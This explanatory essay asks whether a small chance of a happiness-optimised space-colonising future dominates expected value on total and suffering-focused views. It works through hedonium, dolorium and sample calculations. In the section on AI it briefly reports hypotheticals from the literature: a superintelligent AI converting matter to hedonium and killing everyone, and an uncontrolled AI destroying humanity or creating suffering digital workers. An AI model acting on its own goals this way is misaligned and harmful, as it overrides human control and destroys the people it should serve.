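# Whether a small chance of a vast, happiness-optimised future dominates expected value, on suffering-focused and other moral views

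## What the argument claims and where it comes from

If artificial intelligence makes space colonisation possible, humanity or its successors might use some of the resources they reach to create happiness, perhaps as much as physics allows. A *happiness-optimised future* is one in which agents deliberately use a large share of resources in this way. Some writers argue that such a future would hold so much value that even a small chance of it outweighs everything else that might happen. If they are right, an estimate of the future's value depends almost wholly on how likely such a future is, and hardly at all on whether ordinary life goes well over the next few centuries.

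Someone who counts happiness and suffering equally, and who thinks it good to create new happy people, will find the conclusion hard to avoid. People who care more about preventing suffering can start from the same facts and reach the opposite conclusion.

### Expected value

The *expected value* of a future is the value of each way it could turn out, multiplied by the probability of that outcome and summed over all the outcomes. Suppose a future has a 99% chance of holding 10 units of happiness and a 1% chance of holding 100,000:

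- 0.99 × 10 = 9.9
- 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000

The expected value is 1,009.9 units, and 99% of it comes from an outcome that will almost certainly not occur. That outcome *dominates* the expected value, meaning that it contributes so much to the sum that the other outcome hardly matters. (Decision theorists also speak of "stochastic dominance", which is a different idea.)

A small chance of a vast future can dominate expected value because possible futures differ so much in size. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021), which defends the view that the far-future effects of what we do today matter most, illustrates this with population. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number. But if someone who expects 10 billion people per century for a million years gives a 1% credence to a trillion per century for 100 million years, her expected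 number rises by a factor of a hundred. The largest scenario to which a person gives any credence therefore tends to contribute most of the estimate, provided that probability falls more slowly than size grows. A scenario a million times larger and a million times less likely adds no more than the smaller one.

### The premises

The argument has five premises.

1. Agents could colonise much of the universe, whose energy and matter vastly exceed the Earth's. (Empirical.)
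2. Resources that agents use deliberately for happiness yield far more of it, unit for unit, than resources that support ordinary life. (Empirical, given an account of what happiness is.)
3. The probability that agents will use a large share of resources in this way is small but not negligible. (Empirical.)
4. Value adds up: a further happy life adds as much to the total however many others there are, and whenever it takes place. (Moral.)
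5. One prospect is better than another if its expected value is higher. (Moral, or a principle of rational choice.)

It follows, if the numbers are large enough, that happiness-optimised futures dominate the expected value of the future.

That conclusion is a claim in *axiology*, the theory of which outcomes are better than others. Greaves and MacAskill keep such claims separate from claims about what anyone ought to do, because a person can agree that one outcome is far better than another and still deny a duty to bring it about. The axiology that fits premise 4 most directly is the *total view*, on which an outcome's value is the sum of all the welfare in it, including the welfare of people who would otherwise never have existed. *Classical utilitarianism* combines the total view with a duty to maximise value, and gives equal weight to equal amounts of happiness and suffering.

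None of the five premises mentions suffering, which is a serious gap. If the example above also included a 1% chance of 100,000 units of suffering, and the chance of the ordinary outcome fell to 98%, the two extreme outcomes would cancel and the expected value would fall to 9.8. So the premises support the claim that extreme outcomes contribute the largest amounts to the calculation, but a large positive total requires the further premise that vast happiness is likelier or larger than vast suffering. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume additive welfare and infer that nearly all the expected value "or disvalue" of a future with humanity lies in scenarios with space colonisation. They treat whether that value is positive or negative as a separate question.

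The answer also depends on how much suffering counts. A *suffering-focused view* gives more importance to reducing suffering than to creating happiness. Milder versions give suffering a weight, *w*, which is the number of units of happiness needed to offset one unit of suffering. Classical utilitarians set *w* at 1. With *w* at 2, the three-outcome example comes to about −990. On a *lexical view*, the most extreme kind, some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness can offset it.

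The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) compares efforts to prevent human extinction to buying lottery tickets over the possible futures, a few of them utopian and some terrible. The tickets are worth buying only for someone who expects the ratio of future happiness to future suffering to exceed her own exchange rate between the two. The Center, a research group mainly concerned with suffering on an astronomical scale, still accepts a good part of the argument. It thinks the ratio is plausibly well above one if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. It adds that a few improbable but enormously happy futures account for most of that expected happiness, so the typical future is less likely to be positive than the average suggests.

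### From unused stars to hedonium

Much of the framework comes from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Bostrom observed that starlight is going unused and that an advanced civilisation could use this energy to sustain enormous numbers of people living worthwhile lives. Delaying colonisation therefore prevents more than ten trillion such lives per second, on his most cautious estimate. He still concluded that safety matters far more than the speed of technological progress, because galaxies last for billions of years and human choices could delay colonisation by decades at most. From a utilitarian standpoint, reducing the risk of never colonising by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years.

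Bostrom also argued that one need not be a utilitarian to regret the waste. The loss is still enormous for someone who values noble character, close relationships or beauty instead of pleasure, provided her view meets two conditions. It must be *aggregative*, meaning that one person's welfare counts no less because many other people are also happy. It must also not discount for time, so that a good life counts the same whenever someone lives it. He thought both conditions could be relaxed. If diversity is part of the good, extra people may add less and less diversity, but the conclusion still holds as long as some other significant part of the good keeps increasing with the number of people. It also holds with some discounting of the future.

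The second concession is narrower than it looks. Bostrom gives no rate, and even a low constant rate can undermine the argument. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, and at 0.1% a year a benefit that far off shrinks by a factor of more than 10^43, which the size of the galaxy does little to offset. A discount that levels off after some centuries would not defeat the argument. The aggregation condition is easier to meet, because a moral view needs only one additive component if the numbers are astronomical. Bostrom recognised that views on which only people who will exist anyway matter need separate treatment.

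He also assumed that these lives would be worth living. He called this a weak assumption, because a civilisation able to colonise a supercluster of galaxies could surely provide minimally favourable conditions. Suffering-focused writers rejected this assumption. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, a Center on Long-Term Risk essay begun in December 2011 and revised until 2019, Brian Tomasik judges that colonisation would more likely increase total suffering than reduce it, even if human values shape it. He does not recommend obstructing colonisation. Since many people care a great deal about a future in space, he would let them pursue it in exchange for stronger safeguards against suffering.

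Bostrom had counted lives, but Shulman (2012) counted pleasure and pain directly, which gave the argument its second premise. He wrote *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* a few months after Tomasik began his essay. He reasoned that life as we know it produces very little pleasure or pain for the resources available. The Sun's output is many times the energy that goes into life on Earth, and only part of that energy powers nervous systems. Efficient computers could run emulations of those nervous systems for much less energy. Designers could then strip the software down to whatever features produce the most pleasure on given hardware. These gains multiply, and the end result is *hedonium*, Shulman's name for computing matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy. *Dolorium* is its counterpart for pain.

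A hedonist can then estimate the value of colonising the galaxy by multiplying the expected amount of hedonium by the pleasure each unit yields, and subtracting the expected amount of dolorium times the pain each unit yields. Human and animal life on any planet is too small to affect the result, and Shulman thought that even computers built for other purposes would count for orders of magnitude less. His default guess was that the two substances are equally efficient, in which case the total is positive if somewhat more hedonium than dolorium is expected. He suggested that quite weak benevolence among future agents could produce that surplus. One reader objected in the comments that if colonisation is an open evolutionary contest, the winners will spend their resources on reproduction, and there may be too little of either substance to dominate the total. This is a fair objection to premise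 3, because Shulman describes what would matter if these substances existed but says little about who would make them.

The word "hedonium" caught on, and EA Forum's *Hedonium* credits Shulman with introducing it. Contributors to the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum, were already discussing related ideas in January 2011, when they argued over the difference between "orgasmium", matter that experiences maximal bliss, and "utilitronium", matter that best serves its creator's goals and need not feel anything.

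Many people find hedonium a repellent ideal, but premise 2 does not strictly require it, since a happiness-optimised future could instead contain rich and varied happy lives. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) restate the premise without specifying what is valuable. They argue that the best uses of resources probably achieve much more value per unit than almost any other use, just as the most-cited papers receive far more citations than the typical paper. The best arrangement might be a whole planet with a long history, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. But the best future on one account of welfare may be close to worthless on another. A universe of blissful machines loses almost everything of value if knowledge and friendship matter in themselves, and a universe of rich human-like lives wastes most of its resources if only experience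 matters. The happiness-optimised future that somebody actually builds may therefore be the wrong one on the reader's own view of welfare.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the sequel to that essay, argues that agents might still find the best uses of resources even if only a few are so much better than the rest. It compares this to flight: very few ways of shaping metal make a flying machine, yet aircraft are everywhere because engineers aimed at flight. The analogy shows that people need not be unlikely to hit a narrow target if they aim at it, but not that anyone will aim at happiness on this scale. Passengers had reasons to pay for flight, and people may never have similar reasons to pay for hedonium.

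### What AI does in the argument

Bostrom's most cautious figures involve only biological humans living around other stars, so the argument does not strictly depend on AI. But AI makes every empirical premise easier to believe. A probe that has to navigate to another star, mine materials there and copy itself without help from Earth must run on something like AI. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if AI also drives a rapid industrial expansion, widespread settlement could begin within years or decades, and the first settlers may capture essentially all the resources that will ever be available.

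The passengers could also be digital. Greaves and MacAskill point out that digital minds would survive long voyages more easily than bodies do, could live in many more environments, and could turn energy into conscious life more efficiently. This assumes that a computer can be conscious, which they regard as plausible on the leading theories of mind. If computers can't be conscious, hedonium made of them produces no pleasure, and the argument has to rely on biological lives and much smaller numbers.

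AI may also determine what the resources are used for. Bostrom, in *Science AMA series*, describes a system with hedonism as its final goal, which turns matter into an efficient computer and uses it to run euphoric minds. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, discusses a related case from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. If there are moral truths, hedonistic utilitarianism is the true morality, and a superintelligent AI acts on it, the AI would convert as much matter as it could into hedonium. It would kill everyone in the process, since human brains produce pleasure inefficiently. Bostrom proposed a compromise in which the AI takes almost the whole accessible universe and leaves a preserve, say the Milky Way, for us. By Moorhouse and MacAskill's count of 20 billion galaxies within reach, the preserve would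 reduce the attainable value by about one part in 20 billion. On a strictly additive view, even that is an enormous loss in absolute terms, which indicates how little existing people count in the total.

The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that an AI with no interest in welfare might create suffering minds, as workers or as parts of simulations, whenever doing so served its goals even slightly.

### Small and tiny probabilities

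"Small" in premise 3 means something like 1 in 100. Many people who accept expected value in ordinary cases are reluctant to apply it to tiny probabilities, such as 1 in a trillion. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but whoever takes it will almost certainly save no one and let a thousand people die. *Fanaticism* is the thesis that such a gamble is better than the certain option, however low the probability, if the prize is large enough.

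One can reject fanaticism and still act on a 1 in 100 chance, as everybody does. People even take precautions against far smaller risks. Greaves and MacAskill mention the one-in-a-million chance of dying on a 35-mile cycle ride, and it is not fanatical to wear a helmet against that risk. An objection to trillion-to-one gambles therefore need not apply to the argument, if the chance of a happiness-optimised future really is around 1 in 100.

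But there is no agreed line between the two, and intuitions depend on what one gives up. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guaranteed future in which a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy lives with a gamble that offers a 1 in 100,000 chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. If value grows in proportion to resources, the gamble is vastly better. They grant that choosing it can seem fanatical, although the chance of success is ten times the probability of the cyclist's death.

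The chance that a future comes about also differs from the chance that one person's action brings it about. Greaves and MacAskill suppose that spending $10 billion could cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000. If the effect is proportional, a donor who gives $10,000, a millionth of that sum, cuts the risk by 1 in 100 billion. (They print one in ten billion, an arithmetic error.) She may believe that a happiness-optimised future has a 1 in 100 chance, even though the chance that her donation brings it about is very small.

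## How to set up the expected-value sum

The value of a 1% chance of a happiness-optimised future depends on how much that future would contain and on what happens in the other 99% of cases. To calculate the expected value, one has to estimate the resources within reach, list the main ways a civilisation might use them, and assign each of those possible futures a probability, an amount of happiness and an amount of suffering.

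### How many lives the reachable universe could hold

Bostrom based his 2003 estimate on the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He took it to contain about 10^13 stars. A planet-sized computer drawing on one star might perform 10^42 operations per second, using molecular nanotechnology that engineers have described but nobody has built. A human brain performs about 10^17 operations per second, or fewer. The rest is arithmetic:

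- 10^13 stars × 10^42 operations per second = 10^55 operations per second
- 10^55 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38 simulated human minds running at once

If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay costs roughly 10^38 lives.

These figures put 10^25 minds around each star. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10^26 watts, so each mind would get about 40 watts, while a biological brain runs on about 20. Bostrom's figures therefore require a civilisation that devotes almost all of a star's light to running minds, but not computers that think more efficiently than brains.

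For readers who doubt that minds can run on computers, he gave a more cautious estimate of 10 billion biological humans around each star, or 10^23 in the supercluster. He also mentioned a published estimate of 10^46 lives per century, but set it aside because it assumes that people could use all the lost energy, and no known technology comes close to that.

Bostrom knew that the supercluster is only a small part of what a civilisation might colonise. He limited his estimate to it because the larger the region, the more likely it is that another civilisation will have settled much of it before we arrive.

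Travelling further may not be especially hard. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) sketched a programme for colonising the whole reachable universe and calculated that launching it would take about six hours of the Sun's output. Each probe carries a 30-gram replicator, a machine that lands on an asteroid and uses the material there to build copies of itself. They considered 500 tonnes a safe upper bound for the replicator's mass. If launch energy rises in proportion to mass, replicators that heavy would need some 11,000 years of the Sun's output, a tiny fraction of the five billion years it has left. But they only tried to show that the project is feasible. They took AI and full automation for granted, and for most of the paper they assumed that humanity wants to do it.

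The number of galaxies that probes can reach depends on their speed. A LessWrong summary, *What are the claims arguments made in Eternity in Six Hours*, gives 116 million galaxies at 50% of the speed of light, 762 million at 80%, and 4.13 billion at 99%.

The outer limit is the *affectable universe*, which Ord (2021) defines in *The Edges of Our Universe* as everything that a signal sent from Earth today could ever reach. This region is finite because the expansion of space is accelerating, and its radius is 16.5 billion light years. Ord estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. His galaxy count is well above 4.13 billion, probably in part because he used a newer estimate of how densely galaxies fill space.

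Several writers have estimated how many lives resources like these could support. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, multiplied the population that each region could support by the time a civilisation might last there. Newberry also cites two later figures, from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, that cover the whole future instead of a single century. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, repeats a much smaller estimate by Greaves and MacAskill, who assume only a 1% chance that people survive on Earth for another billion years, with 10 billion lives per century.

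| Estimate | Region and period | Biological lives | Digital lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill | Earth, a billion years, at a 1% chance | 10^15 | – |
| Bostrom, 2003 | Virgo Supercluster, one century | 10^23 | 10^38 |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Reachable universe, whole future | 10^35 | 10^58 |
| Newberry | Solar System, whole future | 10^27 | 10^30 |
| Newberry | Milky Way, whole future | 10^36 | 10^45 |
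| Newberry | Affectable universe, whole future | 10^45 | 10^54 |

Only the Greaves and MacAskill figure is an expected number, which already includes a probability. The others are numbers of lives that could exist if a civilisation settled and filled the region.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The choice between biological and digital people makes the largest difference, 15 orders of magnitude in Bostrom's 2003 estimate and 23 in his later one. Much of that gap comes from how much starlight each population is assumed to use. With 10 billion biological people per star, almost all the light goes unused. Newberry assumes instead that biological people could live on the Sun's entire output, about two billion times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and estimates that the Solar System could support 2 × 10^19 of them at a time. On Bostrom's assumptions, the same star could support about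 10^25 digital people. So about nine of his original 15 orders of magnitude come from using the star's whole output, and only about six from replacing bodies with computers.

The later biological figure is low for a similar reason. According to *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment*, also on LessWrong, it is based on one star in ten having a habitable planet that supports a billion people for a billion years. Bostrom thought the figure far too low, because a civilisation could take apart uninhabitable planets to build habitats.

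Newberry warns that the paper, a working draft, likely contains errors, and it has at least two. Multiplying 2 × 10^19 people per star by the 10^11 stars of the Milky Way gives 2 × 10^30, but Newberry prints 10^25, so the biological figures for the galaxy and everything beyond it are about 200,000 times too low by the paper's own reasoning. The headline estimate of 10^30 expected lives is also hard to reconcile with the table, since giving the largest digital scenario a one-in-a-trillion chance would alone add 10^42 expected lives.

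The sum also depends on a civilisation's source of energy. Most estimates count starlight, but Ord points out that stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light. Matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light, so a civilisation that learned to use this could get more than fifty times as much energy from the same star.

A civilisation might gain far more by waiting than by expanding from one galaxy to 20 billion. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to the temperature, and the universe is cooling as it expands. In 500 billion years the background temperature will be about a trillionth of what it is now, so a civilisation could in principle do a trillion times as much computing with the same energy. Ord treats this gain as an upper bound, because it may be impossible to build hardware that works reliably in such cold, and he notes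 that other physicists have questioned the strategy.

Speed makes less difference than any of this, although slow probes can still reach much less. If a spacecraft can keep up its speed, the reachable volume grows with the cube of that speed, so a civilisation limited to 10% of the speed of light could reach a thousandth of the affectable universe. Armstrong and Sandberg's counts fall more steeply. At 50% of the speed of light, their probes reach under 3% of the galaxies they could reach at 99%, whereas the cube rule predicts about 13%. This is probably because their probes coast after launch and lose speed as space expands, while Ord assumes that spacecraft keep thrusting or break the journey into shorter hops. Delay hardly matters on either account. Ord calculates that waiting 50 million years would lose 1% of what is now reachable.

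Two further uncertainties are harder to quantify. One is whether other civilisations already occupy some of the territory, or soon will. The other is whether the density of dark energy, the unknown form of energy that drives the universe's accelerating expansion, stays constant, as the standard model assumes. If it does not, the number of reachable galaxies might have no finite limit, or the expansion might eventually tear galaxies and even atoms apart.

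Most of this uncertainty cancels out when we compare civilisations that would settle the same region for the same length of time. If the region turns out to be ten times larger than expected, each of those futures contains ten times as much happiness and suffering, so the ratios between them stay the same. The size of the universe does affect how futures with colonisation compare with futures without it. A billion years of 10 billion people per century on Earth comes to 10^17 lives, against 10^45 in Newberry's estimate for biological people across the affectable universe. Which colonised future contributes most to the sum depends on how likely each one is and on how much happiness and suffering it produces from the same resources.

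### Recording happiness and suffering separately

Even if digital people can be conscious, converting a number of lives into an amount of welfare requires deciding how much each being counts and whether its life is good or bad.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz show how easily a single net figure can change sign. They modelled a civilisation like ours spreading through space and taking farmed and wild animals with it. When they weighted each being by its number of neurons, the future came out positive, because the good lives of humans outweighed the suffering of animals. When they used the square root of that number, the future came out negative. An animal with a millionth as many neurons as a human then counts for a thousandth as much as a human rather than a millionth. This gives far more weight to small wild animals, which are extremely numerous and whose lives may well contain more suffering than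 happiness. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that other low-confidence assumptions in the model could flip the sign again.

A net value of "+1" for this future could mean a little happiness and almost no suffering, or vast amounts of both that nearly cancel. The difference doesn't matter to a classical utilitarian, but it matters a great deal to someone who gives suffering more weight.

The formula therefore keeps the two apart. Let *p* be the probability of a future, *H* the happiness it contains, *S* the suffering it contains, and *w* the weight on suffering. Then:

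Expected value = sum over all futures of *p* × (*H* − *w* × *S*)

An equivalent method is to add up expected happiness (the sum of *p* × *H*) and expected suffering (the sum of *p* × *S*) separately, then subtract *w* times the second total from the first. People who disagree about *w* can then share both totals and differ only in the last step. They must measure happiness and suffering in comparable units, so that a *w* of 1 has a definite meaning.

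Gottlieb, following a 2018 proposal by Althaus, tests whether the expected ratio of happiness to suffering exceeds *w*, the same test used in the Center on Long-Term Risk's lottery comparison. This is a quick way to find the sign of the expected value, but not its size. A future with 2 units of happiness and 1 of suffering has the same ratio as one with 2,000 and 1,000, though at *w* = 1 the larger future is worth a thousand times as much. The ratio must also be expected happiness divided by expected suffering, rather than the average of each future's ratio. A future with no suffering has no finite ratio, so an average that included it would be meaningless.

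### Five possible futures

The following example uses five futures and simple numbers to show how the calculation works. **The numbers are invented**, and nobody should quote them as estimates.

- **A, no colonisation.** Humanity dies out or stays on Earth, and nobody else uses the resources.
- **B, ordinary flourishing.** People spread through space and mostly live good lives, with some suffering, but they don't set out to create as much happiness as possible.
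- **C, neglected workers.** A civilisation runs its economy on sentient digital workers and pays little attention to how they feel.
- **D, happiness-optimised.** Agents devote a large share of their resources to creating happiness.
- **E, suffering-optimised.** Agents devote a similar share to creating suffering, as they would if they filled space with dolorium.

One unit is the net welfare of future B, so a single unit already represents a civilisation spread across a great many galaxies.

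| Future | Probability | Happiness | Suffering | Expected happiness | Expected suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.189 | 1 | 6 | 0.189 | 1.134 |
| D | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| E | 0.001 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | | | 10.549 | 2.194 |

At *w* = 1 the expected value is 10.549 − 2.194 = +8.355. Future D supplies 95% of the expected happiness, although it has only a 1% chance. The outcome has a 99% chance of being worth 1 unit or less, far below the expected value. Future A, which is worth nothing, is as likely as all the others together.

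If D's 1% probability goes to A instead, expected happiness drops to 0.549, expected suffering stays at 2.194, and the expected value becomes −1.645. Giving the 1% to B or C changes that result by no more than 0.05. So someone who accepts the table's other numbers and weighs happiness and suffering equally should think this future good or bad in expectation depending on whether she includes D.

Each 0.1% of probability that moves from A to D adds one unit, so D needs a probability of only about 0.16%, or roughly 1 in 600, for the sum to break even. On these numbers, the expected value is negative only if D is less likely than that.

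Expected suffering is less concentrated. C supplies 52% of it and E supplies 46%, even though C is 189 times as likely as E. Someone who wanted to reduce expected suffering would therefore have to take seriously both the neglect that makes C bad and the small chance that somebody deliberately produces suffering on a vast scale.

The zeros for future A rest on two assumptions. The first is that life on Earth involves too few lives to affect the sum, which is reasonable given a ratio of roughly 10^17 lives to 10^45. The second is that the rest of the universe stays empty if humanity doesn't colonise it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that extraterrestrials or an uncontrolled AI built by humans might settle it instead. If an AI wiped out humanity and then filled space with suffering workers, the result would belong under C, not A.

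### Where the sum can go wrong

People who find the argument attractive sometimes include D and forget about E. This has a small effect in the example, where D is ten times as likely as E. Moving E's probability to A raises the expected value from 8.355 to 9.355. But if D and E each had a 1% chance, with the extra probability for E coming from A, the expected value would be −0.645. Leaving out E also matters much more as *w* rises. At *w* = 5, the full sum is −0.421, while the sum without E is +4.579. The probability given to E has to be a judgement about how the world might go, and omitting the row amounts to judging that the probability is zero.

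Netting too early causes a subtler error. Suppose that someone records only the net value of each future: +1 for B, −5 for C, +1,000 for D and −1,000 for E. At *w* = 1 she gets the right answer. Later she decides that suffering should count five times as much, and she multiplies the negative futures by five. She now gets:

- Positive futures: 0.30 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.3
- Negative futures: 5 × (0.189 × 5 + 0.001 × 1,000) = 9.725

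Her total of +0.575 has the wrong sign, since the correct figure is −0.421. She gave the suffering in B no extra weight, because B is good overall, and she weighted the suffering in C only after subtracting C's happiness from it.

Gottlieb's definition of a suffering catastrophe could encourage the same mistake. He reserves the term for cases in which lives go vastly worse on the whole, because any population growth adds some suffering. That definition is sensible, but the suffering in good futures still belongs in the sum, and on a suffering-focused view it may be a large part of what is at stake in colonising space.

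Another mistake is to confuse an outcome's overall probability with its probability given that colonisation happens. In the example, D has a 1% chance overall but a 2% chance given colonisation, because colonisation has a 50% chance. A forecaster thinking about what spacefaring civilisations do will naturally estimate the second number. If she puts it into the table without halving it, she doubles D's contribution, and her probabilities add up to more than 1.

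The factor of 1,000 is an assumption. Nobody has measured how much happiness a deliberately optimised future would yield compared with an ordinary one. We can't infer it from the large gaps between biological and digital lives, because the people in B might also be digital. The table below keeps the probabilities fixed and changes the amounts in D and E together, at *w* = 1.

| Happiness in D and suffering in E | D's share of expected happiness | Expected value |
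|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | −0.555 |
| 100 | 65% | +0.255 |
| 1,000 | 95% | +8.355 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99% | +8,999.355 |

The sum breaks even at a factor of about 72. At a factor of 10, D is one term among several and matters less than the neglected workers in C. At a factor of a million, D and E make up nearly all of the sum, and its sign depends on which of them is likelier and on the weight given to suffering.

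D and E may need to change separately. If creating pleasure is harder than creating pain, D might hold 100 units while E still held 1,000, and the expected value would be −0.645. The factor could also be far above 1,000. Waiting for a colder universe, for instance, would mainly benefit agents who want to get as much as possible out of their resources and don't mind when they get it. People living ordinary lives would have little reason to wait 500 billion years.

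Someone who is unsure about the factor should use its average, not her best guess, because the two can differ greatly. Suppose she thinks the factor is probably 10 but gives a 1% chance to a million. The average is then about 10,000. If the probabilities of D and E don't depend on the factor, her expected value is about +89, whereas her best guess would give −0.555. More than 99% of her expected happiness now comes from the case where D occurs and the factor is a million, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000.

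## How likely futures optimised for happiness or for suffering are

A happiness-optimised future would come about only if someone wanted it. Few people today want to fill galaxies with bliss, but even fewer want to fill them with agony. Optimists therefore expect powerful agents to pursue happiness more often than suffering. Since deliberately pursuing either one produces far more of it per unit of resources than anything else does, they expect the good to outweigh the bad.

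### Why agents might aim at happiness more often than at suffering

Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare what future agents will want for beings other than themselves with what we would want after long, well-informed reflection. The two sets of preferences might be *parallel* (future agents value what we would value), *orthogonal* (each side is indifferent to what the other values) or *anti-parallel* (future agents value exactly what we would disvalue).

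Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that future agents are both likely to have preferences parallel to ours and likely to have orthogonal ones, but that anti-parallel preferences are rare. Future agents who care about moral reflection will have more intelligence, time and evidence for it than we do, so they have some chance of reaching the same conclusions we would. Agents who don't care about it will probably want something unrelated to welfare, because the range of possible goals is vast. For example, an AI that maximises the number of paperclips would not be opposed to flourishing life in itself.

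The size of that range supports less than it seems to. Exact agreement with our values takes up as little of the range as exact opposition, so if goals were distributed at random, agents that favour happiness would be as rare as agents that oppose it. The argument works only if something draws future agents towards our values, such as inheritance from us or shared reflection. But agents that inherit human values may also inherit human cruelty, so the argument depends on how much of each there is in people now.

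Brauner and Grosse-Holz are fairly confident that futures optimised for happiness are more likely than futures optimised for suffering. Most people would prefer others to be happy if it cost them nothing, while few have any general wish for others to suffer. Laws widen the gap because they forbid hurting people but not helping them. If 5% of a society wanted to torment some group and 95% objected, fewer than 5% would do it. People cause a great deal of suffering today, but mostly because they are indifferent or lazy. Brauner and Grosse-Holz admit that all this is hard to quantify. As one measure, they suggest comparing the money people spend on helping others with the money they spend on harming others for its own sake. Some state budgets clearly count as spending on help, and part of military spending perhaps counts as spending on harm.

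Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, thinks that how good a world is depends mostly on how much deliberate effort goes into making it good, even if that effort is a small part of everything that goes on, so altruists don't need to be a majority. But Dickens (2020) notes in *"Disappointing Futures" Might Be As Important As Existential Risks* that a few altruists may not have the resources to create most of the future's value.

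For one calculation Brauner and Grosse-Holz put a number on the difference. They assume that future agents will spend 40 times as many resources on altruistic aims as on anti-altruistic ones, while perhaps spending most of what they have on neither. They label this and the other inputs "wild guesses". The calculation concerns a universe that may already contain suffering beings whom our descendants could help:

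- There is a 20% chance that such beings exist.
- If they do, 25% of altruistic resources go to relieving their suffering.
- A unit of resources relieves as much suffering as it could create.

In expectation, 5% of altruistic resources relieve suffering, so every 40 units of altruistic effort produce 2 units of relief, against 1 unit of suffering that anti-altruists create. On these estimates, humanity's spread reduces suffering on balance. The paper treats the margin as an upper bound, because the universe may not contain enough suffering for that much help to relieve.

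A critic who granted every other step would allow a ratio of 10 to 1 at the highest. His reason is that the agents who spread most successfully will probably favour existence and growth, and may increase suffering even when they mean to help. At 10 to 1 the result reverses, with half a unit of relief for each unit of new suffering. The break-even ratio is 20 to 1, which lies between the two guesses. Nobody has measured either of them, and it is hard to see how anyone could. (The five-future example happens to match the lower one, since it makes future D ten times as likely as future E.)

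### Whether a wish for happiness would survive a race to colonise

Even if many people wanted a happy universe, others who cared only about expansion might colonise it first. Shulman examined this worry by imagining two neighbouring civilisations. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. It seems the Locusts should win, because they divert no resources to happiness.

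Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would spread almost exactly as fast as the Locusts. Both civilisations have to send out self-copying probes, each carrying an AI, star charts and a technical library, perhaps many exabytes of data. An instruction to start producing welfare later, or simply to obey later orders from home, might add a billionth to that data. Because data is a small part of a probe's mass compared with fuel, engines and shielding, Shulman guesses that the instruction might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, far less than the random differences caused by uneven distances between stars.

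The expansion of space limits how far any probe can go, and the probes would reach that limit long before that delay opened a large gap between them. Without the limit, even that delay would eventually matter, because the faster probes would surround the slower ones and take everything beyond. The Eudaimonians' purpose also wouldn't erode through copying errors, as it might in living things, because computers can compare redundant copies and correct them.

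The Eudaimonians also have to avoid devoting resources to happiness too early. Racers can burn whole solar systems for slight gains in speed, and at first the Eudaimonians would too, because the territory they gain is worth more than what they burn. As the reachable universe fills up, these sacrifices gain less and less. When the Eudaimonians settle their last systems, they have nowhere left to send probes and can devote everything there to welfare. If each civilisation ends up with half the universe, the Eudaimonians lose half of the possible value, which is minor in an expected value calculation where outcomes differ by factors of a thousand or more.

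One objection from Shulman's readers was that the Eudaimonians might have to use all their resources to defend captured systems against attack. Shulman replied that interstellar distances favour the defender. He conceded that the need for defence could spoil very slow plans, such as waiting trillions of years for the universe to cool, but said a threatened civilisation could still use its energy quickly. His reply implies that the need for defence does not make a happiness-optimised future less likely but could make it smaller, because the largest theoretical gains come from waiting.

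A reader raised the more basic objection that somebody would have to write the instruction, although they would gain nothing from it. Shulman thought that such a large project would need broad support, and that few people would support pure replication. The reader answered that backers might prefer private digital paradises containing simulated characters who really suffer. Shulman expected such people to spend a little on addressing their moral concerns, much as people now buy carbon offsets, and thought that a passionate minority could pay for enough hedonium to outweigh a much larger amount of unpleasant simulation. The reader also worried that the probes themselves might suffer. Shulman replied that they would be mostly fuel and machinery and would do little computing. The reader kept some doubts but concluded that he had been at least somewhat too pessimistic.

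The story begins with a civilisation that already wants happiness, but competition may eliminate that desire before any probe leaves. In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik recalls a scenario of Bostrom's in which agents who care about fun, leisure and relationships lose out to agents who have given these up. Only a single world authority could stop this process, and its goals might be inhuman too.

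Christiano believes that long-run competition selects for patience more than for selfishness. An agent who wants to do good over billions of years will see that it needs power first, and will gather resources as eagerly as an egoist. Egoists also usually lose interest in what happens after they die. Tomasik accepts that altruism might survive this way but doubts that it would prevail, because humane values have only mild control over the world now and he would be surprised if they gained much more.

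Patience is also compatible with almost any goal. A paperclip maximiser or a sadist could wait a billion years. A dictator who expected to live forever would have selfish reasons to plan for the distant future, so selfishness need not imply a short time horizon.

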